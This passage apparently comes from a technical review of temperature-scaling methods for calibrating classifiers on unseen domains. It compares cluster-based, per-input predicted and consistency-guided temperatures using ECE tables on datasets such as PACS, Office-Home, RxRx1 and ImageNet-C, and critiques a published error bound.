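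Clusters are most useful when the pooled temperature gives worse calibration than no temperature scaling. This happened in 12 splits across both datasets, and the nearest cluster's temperature beat the pooled one in all of them. Nine of these splits were on DomainNet, where they account for 62% of the nearest cluster's total advantage over the pooled temperature. A photograph can use the temperature fitted to a cluster of paintings, so drawings in the validation data affect its calibration less.

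Anyone fitting a calibrator on several domains can check for this problem before deployment by holding out each domain in turn, fitting on the rest, and comparing the calibrated and uncalibrated results on the held-out domain. If a pooled temperature worsens calibration on the easiest source domain, it may well do the same on an easy new one.

### Counting domains instead of images

Gong and colleagues measured sampling noise by drawing 1,000 random sets of test images in each split. Within a split, the standard deviation of ECE was below 1 point on Office-Home and at most about 0.4 points on DomainNet. Across splits, it was 3.0 points on Office-Home and 4.9 on DomainNet with the pooled temperature, and 3.2 and 3.1 with the nearest cluster's temperature. ECE therefore depends far more on the choice of domains than on the choice of images within them.

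If a study averages a result over $D$ independent test domains with $n$ images each, the squared standard error of the average is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{1}{D}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of true results between domains and $\sigma^2/n$ is the noise from having a limited number of images. More images shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more domains, so the effective sample size is close to the number of held-out domains.

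On DomainNet, the nearest cluster's advantage over the pooled temperature, averaged by test style, is 1.9, −0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1.7 and 4.0 points, in the order of the table. The mean is 1.4 points, but with six values its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.0, so the true advantage could be zero. Ten splits share each test style, so treating all 60 splits as independent would make the interval too narrow, at 0.4 to 2.4. Even the six averages are not fully independent, because every style reappears in the training and calibration data of other splits.

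Distinguishing an advantage of 1.4 points from zero would take about eight independent test domains, assuming the same spread between styles. Office-Home has four, too few to establish a difference of 0.2 points in either direction.

### Later tests on images

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, added three more datasets and found almost no benefit from clusters. They trained ResNet18 on three domains, fitted the calibrators on held-out images from the same three, and tested on a fourth. Average ECE in per cent over five runs was:

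| Dataset | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Nearest cluster | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.83 | 9.06 | 8.80 | 3.60 |
| VLCS | 16.93 | 14.00 | 13.73 | 8.69 |
| Office-Home | 10.47 | 9.79 | 9.81 | 3.05 |
| Digits-DG | 12.55 | 11.08 | 10.96 | 4.74 |

The nearest cluster's temperature beat the pooled temperature on 11 of the 16 test domains, but usually by a few tenths of a point or less. With either one, most of the gap to the oracle remained. A likely reason is that the classifier had trained on all the calibration domains. If it does well on all of them, every cluster needs a similar temperature, and none of these temperatures suits a domain where the classifier does badly. Gong and colleagues avoid this by training on some domains and calibrating on others, but this lowers accuracy.

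Calibration again made ECE worse on easy domains. On Caltech, the easiest domain in VLCS, ECE was 2.31% with no calibration, 5.38% with the pooled temperature and 5.29% with the nearest cluster's temperature.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues tested per-cluster temperatures on networks trained to label every pixel of a street scene, using daytime images of European cities. With 16 clusters fitted on similar images, calibration improved only slightly on scenes from India or on scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. When the clusters also included labelled images from those settings, ECE fell nearly to the oracle's level in most cases, but the calibrator had then already seen those settings.

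Pictures of the clusters suggest why. When the calibration data covered all the settings, night scenes were assigned to clusters of night scenes, but when it contained only daytime European images, the assignments made little visual sense. Calibrating on a single, fairly uniform domain is a harsh test of the method, but it shows how much the method depends on having a cluster close to the new image.

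De Jorge and colleagues also prove that lowering ECE in every cluster does not always lower it on the merged data. If one cluster is overconfident by 0.10 and another of equal size is underconfident by 0.10, the errors can cancel, as in the earlier two-domain example, to give a merged ECE of 0. If new temperatures then leave both clusters overconfident by 0.05, ECE falls in each cluster but rises to 0.05 on the merged data.

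*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025), a more recent version of the idea, addresses the shortage of labels. It also uses K-means on feature vectors, but adds a penalty that pulls each cluster's calibrator towards one fitted on all the data. A small cluster's calibrator therefore departs from the shared one only if the cluster's data justify it. The confidence for a new input is a weighted mixture of the cluster calibrators' outputs, so it doesn't jump at cluster boundaries.

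On tabular, image and text data, the method matched or improved on strong single calibrators in NLL, with the most consistent gains on tabular data. Lavi and colleagues assume that calibration and test data share a distribution, so their results don't show how the method performs on unseen domains. Pulling each cluster's calibrator towards a shared one would limit the damage from noisy clusters, but it would also keep some of the pooled temperature's error when domains truly differ.

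### Clusters of questions

For language models, the same approach requires a vector, usually called an embedding, for each question. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied it to about 29,000 questions about birth dates, company founders and composers. One way they measured confidence was to ask the model the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agreed. For Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, this measure was close to calibrated on birth dates overall but performed very badly on those of Indian and Chinese people.

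Chen and colleagues group questions with a decision tree instead of K-means. The tree splits the embeddings where the errors in confidence differ, so the questions in each group share a calibration problem as well as a topic. K-means uses only the distance between embeddings, so it may put questions that need different corrections into one cluster. Calibrating each group separately improved the confidence scores, but the test questions were of the same three types as the questions used for fitting.

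Their measurements also suggest that a single correction could do much of the work. They split the error into calibration loss, which a single function of confidence could remove, and grouping loss, which comes from giving the same confidence to questions with different chances of a right answer. In all 12 combinations of model, confidence measure and question type that they report, calibration loss was at least four times the estimated grouping loss. (The estimate is a lower bound, so the true ratio may be smaller.)

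*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a model that judges which of several answers is best, using public benchmarks as ready-made groups. The uncorrected model was heavily overconfident on every benchmark, with ECE between 0.235 and 0.402, and one pooled temperature lowered this to between 0.032 and 0.062. Using a separate temperature for each benchmark helped on some but hurt on JudgeBench. When every group errs in the same direction by a similar amount, splitting the data mostly adds noise.

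Other work uses clusters of questions without fitting a temperature to each. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024) sets confidence targets by cluster, assuming that a model's accuracy is similar on similar questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* uses clusters as groups within which confidence should match accuracy. It forms them from both embeddings and the model's confidence scores. Including the scores helps separate questions that are about the same subject but differ in difficulty, since their embeddings may be close together.

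## Predicting a temperature for each input from its features

With clustering, a new input gets the temperature of the nearest cluster, even if that cluster is far away. In multi-domain temperature scaling, Yu and colleagues instead predict a separate temperature for each input from its feature vector. If the domains are hospitals, two scans from the same hospital can get different temperatures, and a scan from a new hospital can get one that would suit none of the known hospitals. Unlike clustering, the method requires a record of which hospital each labelled scan came from.

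### From domain temperatures to input temperatures

The classifier stays frozen throughout, and the fitting takes three steps:

1. Fit a temperature $T_k$ on the labelled data of each source domain $k$ by minimising NLL.
2. Compute the feature vector $\Psi(x)$ of every input in domain $k$ and label it with $T_k$.
3. Fit a linear function to all the labelled vectors by least squares:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\bigl(\langle \Psi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle - T_k\bigr)^2$$

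The temperature for a new input $x$ is then $T(x) = \langle \Psi(x), \hat\theta\rangle$, and its logits are divided by $T(x)$ as usual. As with clusters, this doesn't require knowing which domain the input comes from.

Every labelled input is a data point, so the coefficients are far more stable than in Gong and colleagues' regression on cluster means. But there are only as many distinct targets as source domains, and one of the datasets below has just four. An easy scan and a hard scan from the same hospital have the same target, so the regression can predict different temperatures for them only if one looks more like scans from another hospital.

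It helps to see what least squares would give if the function could take any shape. The best prediction would be the average target among inputs with the same features:

$$T(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \Psi(x))\,T_k$$

where $P(k \mid \Psi(x))$ is the probability that an input with those features comes from domain $k$. In effect, one guesses the domain and uses its temperature, hedging when the guess is uncertain. This average always lies between the lowest and the highest source temperature. A linear function only approximates it, and beyond the source data it continues in a straight line. Nothing in the method keeps the predicted temperature positive.

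Least squares also penalises temperature errors of the same size equally, even though they can change confidence by different amounts. With two options whose logits differ by 2.197, predicting a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.81, while predicting 3.5 instead of 3 lowers it only from 0.68 to 0.65.

### A third domain outside the first two

In the two-domain example, the logits were identical in A and B, but A needed a temperature of 1 and B one of 2.59. Suppose the feature vector is a single number, 0 for every input in A and 1 for every input in B. The regression fits both domains exactly:

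$$T(x) = 1 + 1.59x$$

Confidence is now 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, so per-domain ECE is 0, where the pooled temperature left 0.10. (The published formula has no constant term, which this example needs, because without one the temperature in A would be 0.)

Now add an unseen domain C with a feature value of 1.5. The regression predicts a temperature of 3.39, which gives a confidence of 0.66. The pooled temperature still gives 0.80. Which is better depends on how accurate the model is in C:

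| Accuracy in C | Error with predicted temperature | Error with pooled temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The predicted temperature does better if accuracy in C is below about 0.73. If the feature measures something like blur, it is reasonable to expect this, since more blur usually means more mistakes. If it only distinguishes two makes of scanner, a value of 1.5 is no evidence about accuracy. Labelled data from A and B isn't enough to tell which kind of feature it is.

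On the other side of A, the errors can be much worse, because a temperature slightly above zero produces near-certainty, while one that is far too high only pushes confidence towards an even split between the options. At a feature value of −0.5, the predicted temperature is 0.20 and confidence exceeds 0.9999. Temperature scaling normally preserves the model's answer, but below −0.63 the predicted temperature is negative, which reverses the order of the logits and gives the highest probability to the option the model rated lowest.

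A simple remedy is to regress the logarithm of the temperature, which keeps the predicted temperature positive. But this is a different guess about temperatures outside the source domains. Lines fitted to $T$, $\log T$ and $1/T$ all match A and B exactly. Halfway between A and B, at 0.5, they give confidences of 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82, and beyond B, at 1.5, they give 0.66, 0.63 and 0.54. The choice of scale matters about twice as much beyond B as it does between A and B, and the source data can't test that choice here.

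### Results on unseen domains

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. For ImageNet-C, they used 200 classes and treated each corruption at each severity as a domain. The clean images and the corruptions at severities 1 and 5 made up the 31 source domains, and the other 45 domains were unseen. RxRx1, the set of microscope images, has four source batches and 14 unseen ones. GLDv2 contains landmark photographs from many contributors, and each contributor counts as a domain. They trained on 500 contributors and kept 44 others with at least 300 photographs each, 30 as source domains and 14 as unseen ones.

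The table gives per-domain ECE on the unseen domains, in per cent:

| Dataset | Network | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C | EfficientNet-b1 | 6.54 | 4.87 | 4.05 |
| ImageNet-C | BiT-M-R50 | 6.32 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
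| RxRx1 | ResNeXt-50 | 20.71 | 11.80 | 5.07 |
| RxRx1 | DenseNet-121 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
| GLDv2 | ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
| GLDv2 | BiT-M-R50 | 13.91 | 9.83 | 9.16 |
| GLDv2 | ViT-Small | 11.00 | 9.65 | 9.01 |

(The paper's prose mixes up the EfficientNet and BiT figures, so these come from its tables.)

Predicted temperatures beat the pooled temperature in all ten rows, but the gain varied widely. For ResNet-50, it was 8.5 points on RxRx1 and about 1 point on each of the other two datasets. On all three datasets, the predicted temperatures were better on more than half of the unseen domains and slightly worse on the rest. The largest gains came on domains where the pooled temperature had an ECE above 8%.

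The split probably explains part of the result on RxRx1. Without calibration, ResNet-50 had a merged ECE of 33.6% on the source batches and 26.2% on the unseen ones. If the error is overconfidence, as is usual, a temperature that suits the source batches overcorrects on the unseen ones and leaves the model underconfident there. The pooled temperature's merged ECE on the unseen batches was 13.5%, almost as high as its per-domain ECE, so nearly all the errors must be in the same direction. With a more typical set of source batches, the pooled temperature might do considerably better. Yu and colleagues plot results for three other random choices of source batches but don't report averages for them.

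ImageNet-C is a weaker test of unseen domains than the number 45 suggests, because it contains the same photographs under every corruption. A calibrator fitted on lightly and heavily blurred versions of a picture may then be tested on the same picture with medium blur.

Merged ECE does not reflect most of the benefit on this dataset. On the unseen ImageNet-C domains, replacing the pooled temperature with predicted ones lowered merged ECE from 2.27% to 1.89% for ResNet-50 but raised it from 1.91% to 2.09% for ViT-Base.

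The linear form of the regression seems to matter little. On RxRx1, Yu and colleagues replaced ordinary least squares with four alternatives: ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients), a version less sensitive to outliers, kernel ridge regression (which can fit curves), and nearest-neighbour regression (which averages the targets of the most similar inputs). For ResNet-50, ECE on the unseen batches ranged from 4.99% with kernel ridge to 5.44% with nearest neighbours, compared with 5.25% for least squares. Nearest-neighbour regression averages known temperatures, so it can't predict one outside their range. It did almost as well as least squares, so the gain on RxRx1 probably doesn't depend on extrapolation.

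The features do help, however. Isotonic regression fits a flexible increasing curve from raw confidence to corrected confidence and uses nothing else about the input. Its ECE on the same unseen batches was 8.99%, better than the pooled temperature's 13.78% but well above the 5.25% from temperatures predicted from features.

In the one test on text, predicting temperatures had almost no advantage over using the pooled temperature. For DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on Amazon product reviews, per-domain ECE on unseen domains was 29.89% with no calibration, 7.77% with the pooled temperature and 7.59% with predicted temperatures. One small model is weak evidence about language models in general, but this test gives no reason to expect the RxRx1 result to carry over to them.

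### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is well calibrated in a new domain, its average confidence there is close to its accuracy. A new hospital could therefore estimate the model's accuracy from unlabelled scans. Yu and colleagues measured how far such estimates miss, averaging the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the domains:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\text{conf}(D_k) - \text{acc}(D_k)\bigr|$$

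On unseen domains with ResNet-50, the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points was:

| Dataset | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5.15 | 3.96 | 1.70 |
| RxRx1 | 26.20 | 13.66 | 4.76 |
| GLDv2 | 9.72 | 9.40 | 8.08 |

An error under 2 points on ImageNet-C is small enough to help decide whether a new kind of corruption needs attention, but an error of 8 points on GLDv2 is not much better than the error from using the raw confidence.

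MAE is a looser requirement than calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Within one domain it can never exceed ECE. (For ResNeXt-50 with the pooled temperature on unseen RxRx1 batches, the published MAE is 12.88 and the published ECE is 11.80, so the two tables can't describe the same predictions. They may come from different runs.)

But MAE has an advantage here, which is that it needs no bins and so has much less sampling noise. With $M$ bins and $n$ test examples, the upward bias of ECE gives even a perfectly calibrated model an average ECE of up to roughly

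$$0.33\sqrt{M/n}$$

Yu and colleagues used 100 bins on ImageNet-C, with 10,000 images per unseen domain (200 classes of 50 photographs each). The noise alone could contribute up to 3.3 points on each unseen domain and up to 4.6 on the source domains, where they tested on half the images.

Those numbers are close to what the method achieved. On the ImageNet-C source domains, predicted temperatures gave an ECE between 3.76% and 3.99% for all four networks, although the networks differed considerably before calibration. I suspect that most of the remaining ECE is noise. If so, the ResNet-50 gain on unseen domains, from 5.70% to 4.55%, understates the improvement, and the fall in MAE from 3.96 to 1.70 points is probably a better guide.

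On GLDv2, the smallest domains have as few as 300 photographs, so with 20 bins, noise could account for up to 8 points of their ECE. But the MAE of 8.08 shows that ResNet-50 also has a large real error there, which predicted temperatures mostly failed to remove.

### Between and beyond the fitted severities

The main ImageNet-C experiment required only interpolation between severities 1 and 5. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues fitted on the clean images and severities 1 to 4 and tested on severity 5, which requires extrapolation. Per-domain ECE at severity 5, in per cent:

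| Network | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.45 | 7.97 | 5.89 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.37 | 10.45 | 8.31 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.05 | 11.01 | 7.71 |
| ViT-Base | 7.02 | 7.33 | 6.16 |

Predicted temperatures again beat the pooled one for every network, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. But in the extrapolation experiment, where the unseen domains lay outside the fitted range, ECE with predicted temperatures was on average 3.1 points higher on those domains than on the source domains, compared with 0.3 points higher in the interpolation experiment.

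The pooled temperature is worse than no calibration for three of the four networks. For EfficientNet, the predicted temperatures are 2.1 points better than the pooled one but 1.9 points worse than no calibration, so a comparison that left out the uncalibrated model would show only the gain.

Yu and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet is an exception because its training included heavily altered images, which makes it perform better than the others on severe corruption. The direction of the errors gives a more specific explanation. In the interpolation experiment, BiT's uncalibrated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 6.08 points per source domain, yet its merged ECE was only 0.90%. Its errors must therefore have opposite signs in different domains, presumably underconfidence on clean or lightly corrupted images and overconfidence on heavily corrupted ones. EfficientNet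 shows the same pattern more weakly, with a per-domain ECE of 6.78% and a merged ECE of 2.88%.

For a model like EfficientNet, fitting on the milder images gives a temperature that raises confidence, or at least doesn't lower it enough. This helps on the source domains, where the pooled temperature reduced EfficientNet's ECE from 6.71% to 4.41%, but it worsens overconfidence at severity 5. ResNet-50 has a merged ECE of 5.40% and a per-domain ECE of 7.36%, so its errors cancel much less. It probably needs lower confidence almost everywhere, and a temperature fitted on mild corruption at least moves it in the right direction.

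Later work has found the same kind of harm with simpler calibrators. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested several calibrators on recent image models and found that they could make calibration worse under severe shifts, most clearly for a model called EVA. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that a temperature fitted on clean images hardly changed ECE under moderate cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after) and increased it under heavier cloud. NLL still improved under the heaviest cloud, so whether a correction counts as harmful can depend on the measure.

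Holding out the most extreme source domain gives some warning of this problem. With severities 1 to 4 available, one could fit the calibrator on 1 to 3 and test it on 4. If it makes the model worse at severity 4, there is little reason to trust it at 5.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Yu and colleagues support the method with a bound, Theorem 5.2, which adapts older results on learning from several domains. Let $h(x)$ be the confidence that a calibrator $h$ gives to input $x$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of calibrators under consideration. For each domain $k$, let $h_k^\star$ be the calibrator with the lowest ECE there. The risk of $h$ in domain $k$ is its average distance from that ideal:

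$$\varepsilon_k(h) = \mathbb{E}_k\bigl|h_k^\star(X) - h(X)\bigr|$$

Let $P_\alpha$ be a mixture of the source domains with weights $\alpha_k$, and let $U$ be the unseen domain. With $n$ examples from each of $K$ source domains, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_U(h) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\hat\varepsilon_k(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\,d(P_\alpha, P_U) \;+\; \lambda(P_\alpha,P_U) \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\text{Pdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\sqrt{nK}}\right)$$

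The four terms on the right are:

- The weighted average of the risks measured on the source data. A calibrator that works well in every source domain makes it small.
- Half the distance between the mixture and the unseen domain. To compute the distance, take any two calibrators in $\mathcal{H}$ and any threshold, and compare how often the two disagree by more than the threshold under each distribution. The distance is the largest such difference, between 0 and 1, and it depends only on the inputs.
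- The smallest total risk that any single calibrator in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve on the mixture and the unseen domain together. It is large if the two need incompatible corrections.
- The error from having limited data. It grows with Pdim, a measure of how flexible the calibrators in $\mathcal{H}$ are, and shrinks with more examples. The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The weights are those that minimise the sum of the second and third terms.

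The bound cannot be computed in advance because its third term involves the ideal calibrator for the unseen domain, and finding that calibrator requires labels from that domain. In domain C, for any fixed weights, the other three terms are the same whether accuracy is 0.6 or 0.9. Only the third term can differ, so without labels the bound cannot be used to tell whether to trust the regression.

The bound is also too loose to be useful in this example. Every input in C has a feature value that never occurs in A or B, so two calibrators can disagree on C while nearly agreeing on the source domains. The distance is therefore 1, and the second term alone is 0.5. No two calibrators can differ by more than that, because confidence with two options lies between 0.5 and 1.

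In the published version, Yu and colleagues argue that the theorem favours multi-domain calibration even if the new domain is very different from the old ones, because the best weights make the two middle terms no larger than they would be for the pooled data. The best weights do this, but a pooled temperature benefits equally, because the theorem holds for every calibrator in $\mathcal{H}$ and every choice of weights. Only the first term differs between calibrators. In the running example with equal weights, that term is 0 for the predicted temperatures and 0.10 for the pooled one. Yet if accuracy in C is 0.9, the pooled temperature is better there by 0.14. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a lower upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.

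The definition of risk also has a problem, because more than one calibrator can have the lowest ECE. Suppose a model gets all of the easy half of a domain's inputs right and 60% of the hard half. A calibrator that gives 1.0 on easy inputs and 0.6 on hard ones has an ECE of 0, but so does one that gives 0.8 on everything. The two differ by 0.2 on every input, so a calibrator identical to the first has a risk of 0 or 0.2 depending on which of them counts as ideal. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that judge answers, makes ECE a secondary measure for a related reason: a constant prediction can look good just by matching the overall rate.

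One can repair the definition by letting $h^\star$ be the true probability that the model's answer is right, given the input. Under covariate shift, this function is the same in every domain. The change also fixes a step in the proof that replaces the mixture's ideal calibrator with each domain's own, as if they were all the same. The third term then measures how closely a calibrator in $\mathcal{H}$ can approximate the true probabilities in both the old domains and the new one. Checking this term still requires labels from the new domain, but it now expresses a clear assumption, open to argument, that accuracy depends on the features in the same simple way everywhere.

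The Brier score avoids the problem in the experiments. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and only the true probabilities minimise it on average. For ResNet-50 on unseen domains, switching from the pooled to the predicted temperature lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.813 on RxRx1, from 0.528 to 0.525 on ImageNet-C and from 0.792 to 0.791 on GLDv2. Because the score squares the errors, removing a 5-point error in confidence lowers it by only a few thousandths, so small changes are expected. By this measure, the RxRx1 gain is clearly real and the GLDv2 gain is negligible.

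### Later tests and variants

Few independent tests of the method exist, and the main one is discouraging. Choi and colleagues, whose cluster results appear above, compared predicted temperatures with the pooled temperature on four datasets. The predicted temperatures had a higher average ECE on PACS (9.50% against 9.06%) and Office-Home (10.30% against 9.79%), and a lower one on VLCS (13.08% against 14.00%) and Digits-DG (10.85% against 11.08%). Each method did better on eight of the 16 test domains.

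Two features of that experiment work against the regression. There were only three source domains, so the regression's targets took only three values. The classifier had also trained on those domains, which probably left their temperatures too similar for the regression to learn much, as with the clusters. Yu and colleagues had only four source batches on RxRx1 and still saw a large gain, but their classifier hadn't trained on them. This suggests that the method needs source domains that differ in how badly the model is calibrated, and that different image styles alone don't guarantee this.

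The most thorough recent comparison is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides. They discuss multi-domain temperature scaling but don't test it, because it needs several labelled domains that reliably capture future shifts, which they call "a highly impractical assumption".

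Whether the first half of that objection applies depends on the setting. A network of 20 hospitals already has several labelled domains, as does anyone who evaluates a language model on a dozen benchmarks. The second half is harder to answer, and EfficientNet at severity 5 is an example of what happens when the assumption fails.

Roschewitz and colleagues test a method that predicts a temperature for each input without needing data from several domains. It uses the distance from an input's features to their nearest neighbours in known data, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs need a larger correction. They found that methods designed for shifts did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones. For single models, adding a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped most, whichever calibrator they used. This often made calibration worse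 on the original domain, but it takes far less work than collecting labels from several domains and would be worth comparing directly with predicted temperatures.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on 3D object detection, addresses two weaknesses of the original regression. It adjusts a shared temperature for each object according to how familiar the object's features are, and limits the adjustment so that a strong shift can't produce an extreme temperature. It also fits the shared temperature and the adjustment together by minimising NLL, which avoids treating all temperature errors as equally serious.

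Limiting the predicted temperature reduces the damage from a bad extrapolation but also the benefit from a good one. If the temperature in the running example were capped at B's 2.59, confidence in C would be 0.70 instead of 0.66. The error would fall from 0.24 to 0.20 if accuracy in C were 0.9, but rise from 0.06 to 0.10 if it were 0.6.

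## Choosing one temperature for consistency across domains

Cluster temperatures and predicted temperatures both vary from input to input. Consistency-guided temperature scaling, proposed by Choi and colleagues, uses one temperature for all inputs but chooses it differently from the pooled temperature. It favours a temperature at which the model's prediction for an image stays close to its prediction for an altered version of that image. The alterations mix features of images from different source domains to roughly imitate the shift to an unseen domain.

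### Swapping style and content

The early layers of a convolutional network turn an image into a set of channels $z$, each a grid of numbers. Every channel has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ over its grid. Choi and colleagues treat these statistics as the image's style $s$ and the normalised remainder as its content $c$:

$$s = (\mu(z), \sigma(z)), \qquad c = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}$$

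Suppose a channel has only two positions, with values 2 and 6. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so its content is −1 and 1. If another image's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, giving the first image that style produces 9 and 11. The second position still has the higher value, but the level and contrast have changed.

The method takes two labelled validation images of the same class, such as a photograph and a sketch of a dog. It computes two altered predictions for the photograph, one using the photograph's content in the sketch's style and the other using the sketch's content in the photograph's style. The swap happens after the first block of a ResNet18, and the remaining layers turn the altered features into logits. The images must share a class because swapping content would otherwise change the correct label.

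### Unstable predictions are overconfident

Before fitting any temperature, Choi and colleagues tested whether instability is related to calibration. They used PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained a model on three of the domains and made several versions of each test image from the fourth, one in its own style and one in a random style from each training domain. To vary content, they added random noise at four increasing levels. They measured instability by how much the logits varied across the versions of each image.

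Images with more variable logits had a higher ECE. For both style and content, the 5% with the most variable logits were overconfident compared with the 5% with the least variable. The analysis only shows a correlation, though Choi and colleagues call it a causality analysis. A single temperature also can't lower confidence on the images with more variable logits without lowering it on the others.

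### Which way the objective pushes

The new objective adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L(T) = L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With $f_i$ for the logits of image $i$ and $f^{(s_j,c_i)}$ for its logits in the style of image $j$, the terms are

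$$L_{\text{style}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{softmax}(f_i/T)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(f^{(s_j,c_i)})\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{content}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{softmax}(f_i/T)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(f^{(s_i,c_j)})\bigr)$$

The temperature divides only the original logits. If it also divided the altered logits, a very high temperature would make both predictions uniform and bring the divergence to zero for any images. Because the altered prediction is fixed, the original prediction has to move towards it to reduce the divergence.

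Differentiating with respect to $\beta = 1/T$ shows the direction. For original logits $f$, altered logits $f'$ and scaled prediction $p$,

$$\frac{dD_{\text{KL}}}{d\beta} = \beta\,\text{Var}_p(f) - \text{Cov}_p(f, f')$$

where the variance and covariance are taken over the options, weighted by $p$. If the swap halves the logits, the divergence is lowest at $T = 2$. If the swap changes nothing, it is lowest at $T = 1$, so the term pulls the temperature back towards no correction. It raises the temperature only when altered predictions are less confident than the originals or favour other options.

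In the two-option example, the logits differ by 2.197 and confidence is 0.9. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on the source data, so the pooled temperature is 1. If a new style halves the logit difference, the style term alone would give $T = 2$ and a confidence of 0.75. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no content term, the compromise is $T = 1.38$ and a confidence of 0.83. Compared with $T = 1$, this lowers the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.13 in an unseen domain where accuracy is 0.7, but raises it from 0 to 0.07 in one where accuracy is still 0.9.

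The content term can raise the temperature even if style has no effect, because the model may be wrong about the other image. At 90% accuracy, the model is right about exactly one of the two images 18% of the time, and the altered prediction then favours the opposite option. Averaged over pairs, the altered gap shrinks to 64% of the original. The content term alone would give $T = 1.56$, even though these confidences were already correct.

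The result therefore depends on the weights. Choi and colleagues say that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can be chosen for each dataset using the validation set. NLL on that set can't be the criterion, because the pooled temperature already minimises it, so the best weights would always be zero. It would be fairer to hold out each source domain in turn and choose the weights that work best on the held-out domains.

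### Results on four datasets

Choi and colleagues tested the method in the same experiments as the cluster and predicted temperatures above. They also included a single temperature fitted on validation images with added noise. Average ECE in per cent was:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 9.83 | 16.93 | 10.47 | 12.55 |
| Pooled temperature | 9.06 | 14.00 | 9.79 | 11.08 |
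| Temperature from noisy images | 9.19 | 15.13 | 6.04 | 7.32 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.80 | 13.73 | 9.81 | 10.96 |
| Predicted temperature | 9.50 | 13.08 | 10.30 | 10.85 |
| Consistency-guided temperature | 4.31 | 12.90 | 4.75 | 6.53 |
| Oracle temperature | 3.60 | 8.69 | 3.05 | 4.74 |

The consistency-guided temperature has a lower average ECE than every method except the oracle on every dataset. It closes 87% of the gap between the pooled temperature and the oracle on PACS, 75% on Office-Home and 72% on Digits-DG, but only 21% on VLCS. On VLCS, its average ECE is 0.18 points lower than that of predicted temperatures, a difference well within the confidence intervals. The four collections in VLCS are all photographs, so exchanging styles between them may change the predictions too little to help.

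The averages hide three domains where the method does harm:

| Dataset | Unseen domain | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Consistency-guided | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art | 11.07 | 9.70 | 3.20 | 3.82 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 12.32 | 11.30 | 3.05 | 5.34 |
| PACS | Photo | 1.30 | 1.01 | 8.59 | 1.15 |
| PACS | Sketch | 14.62 | 14.21 | 2.38 | 4.07 |
| VLCS | Caltech | 2.31 | 5.38 | 11.30 | 2.15 |
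| VLCS | LabelMe | 32.01 | 29.03 | 24.09 | 15.10 |
| VLCS | Pascal | 12.68 | 7.01 | 6.01 | 6.96 |
| VLCS | Sun | 20.71 | 14.57 | 10.18 | 10.53 |
| Office-Home | Art | 12.22 | 11.41 | 4.56 | 3.07 |
| Office-Home | Clip art | 17.14 | 16.47 | 8.33 | 4.26 |
| Office-Home | Product | 6.27 | 5.54 | 3.24 | 2.28 |
| Office-Home | Real world | 6.25 | 5.75 | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| Digits-DG | MNIST | 1.65 | 1.13 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
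| Digits-DG | MNIST-M | 23.64 | 21.21 | 12.50 | 6.04 |
| Digits-DG | SVHN | 18.10 | 16.60 | 9.68 | 6.77 |
| Digits-DG | SYN | 6.79 | 5.38 | 1.89 | 4.64 |

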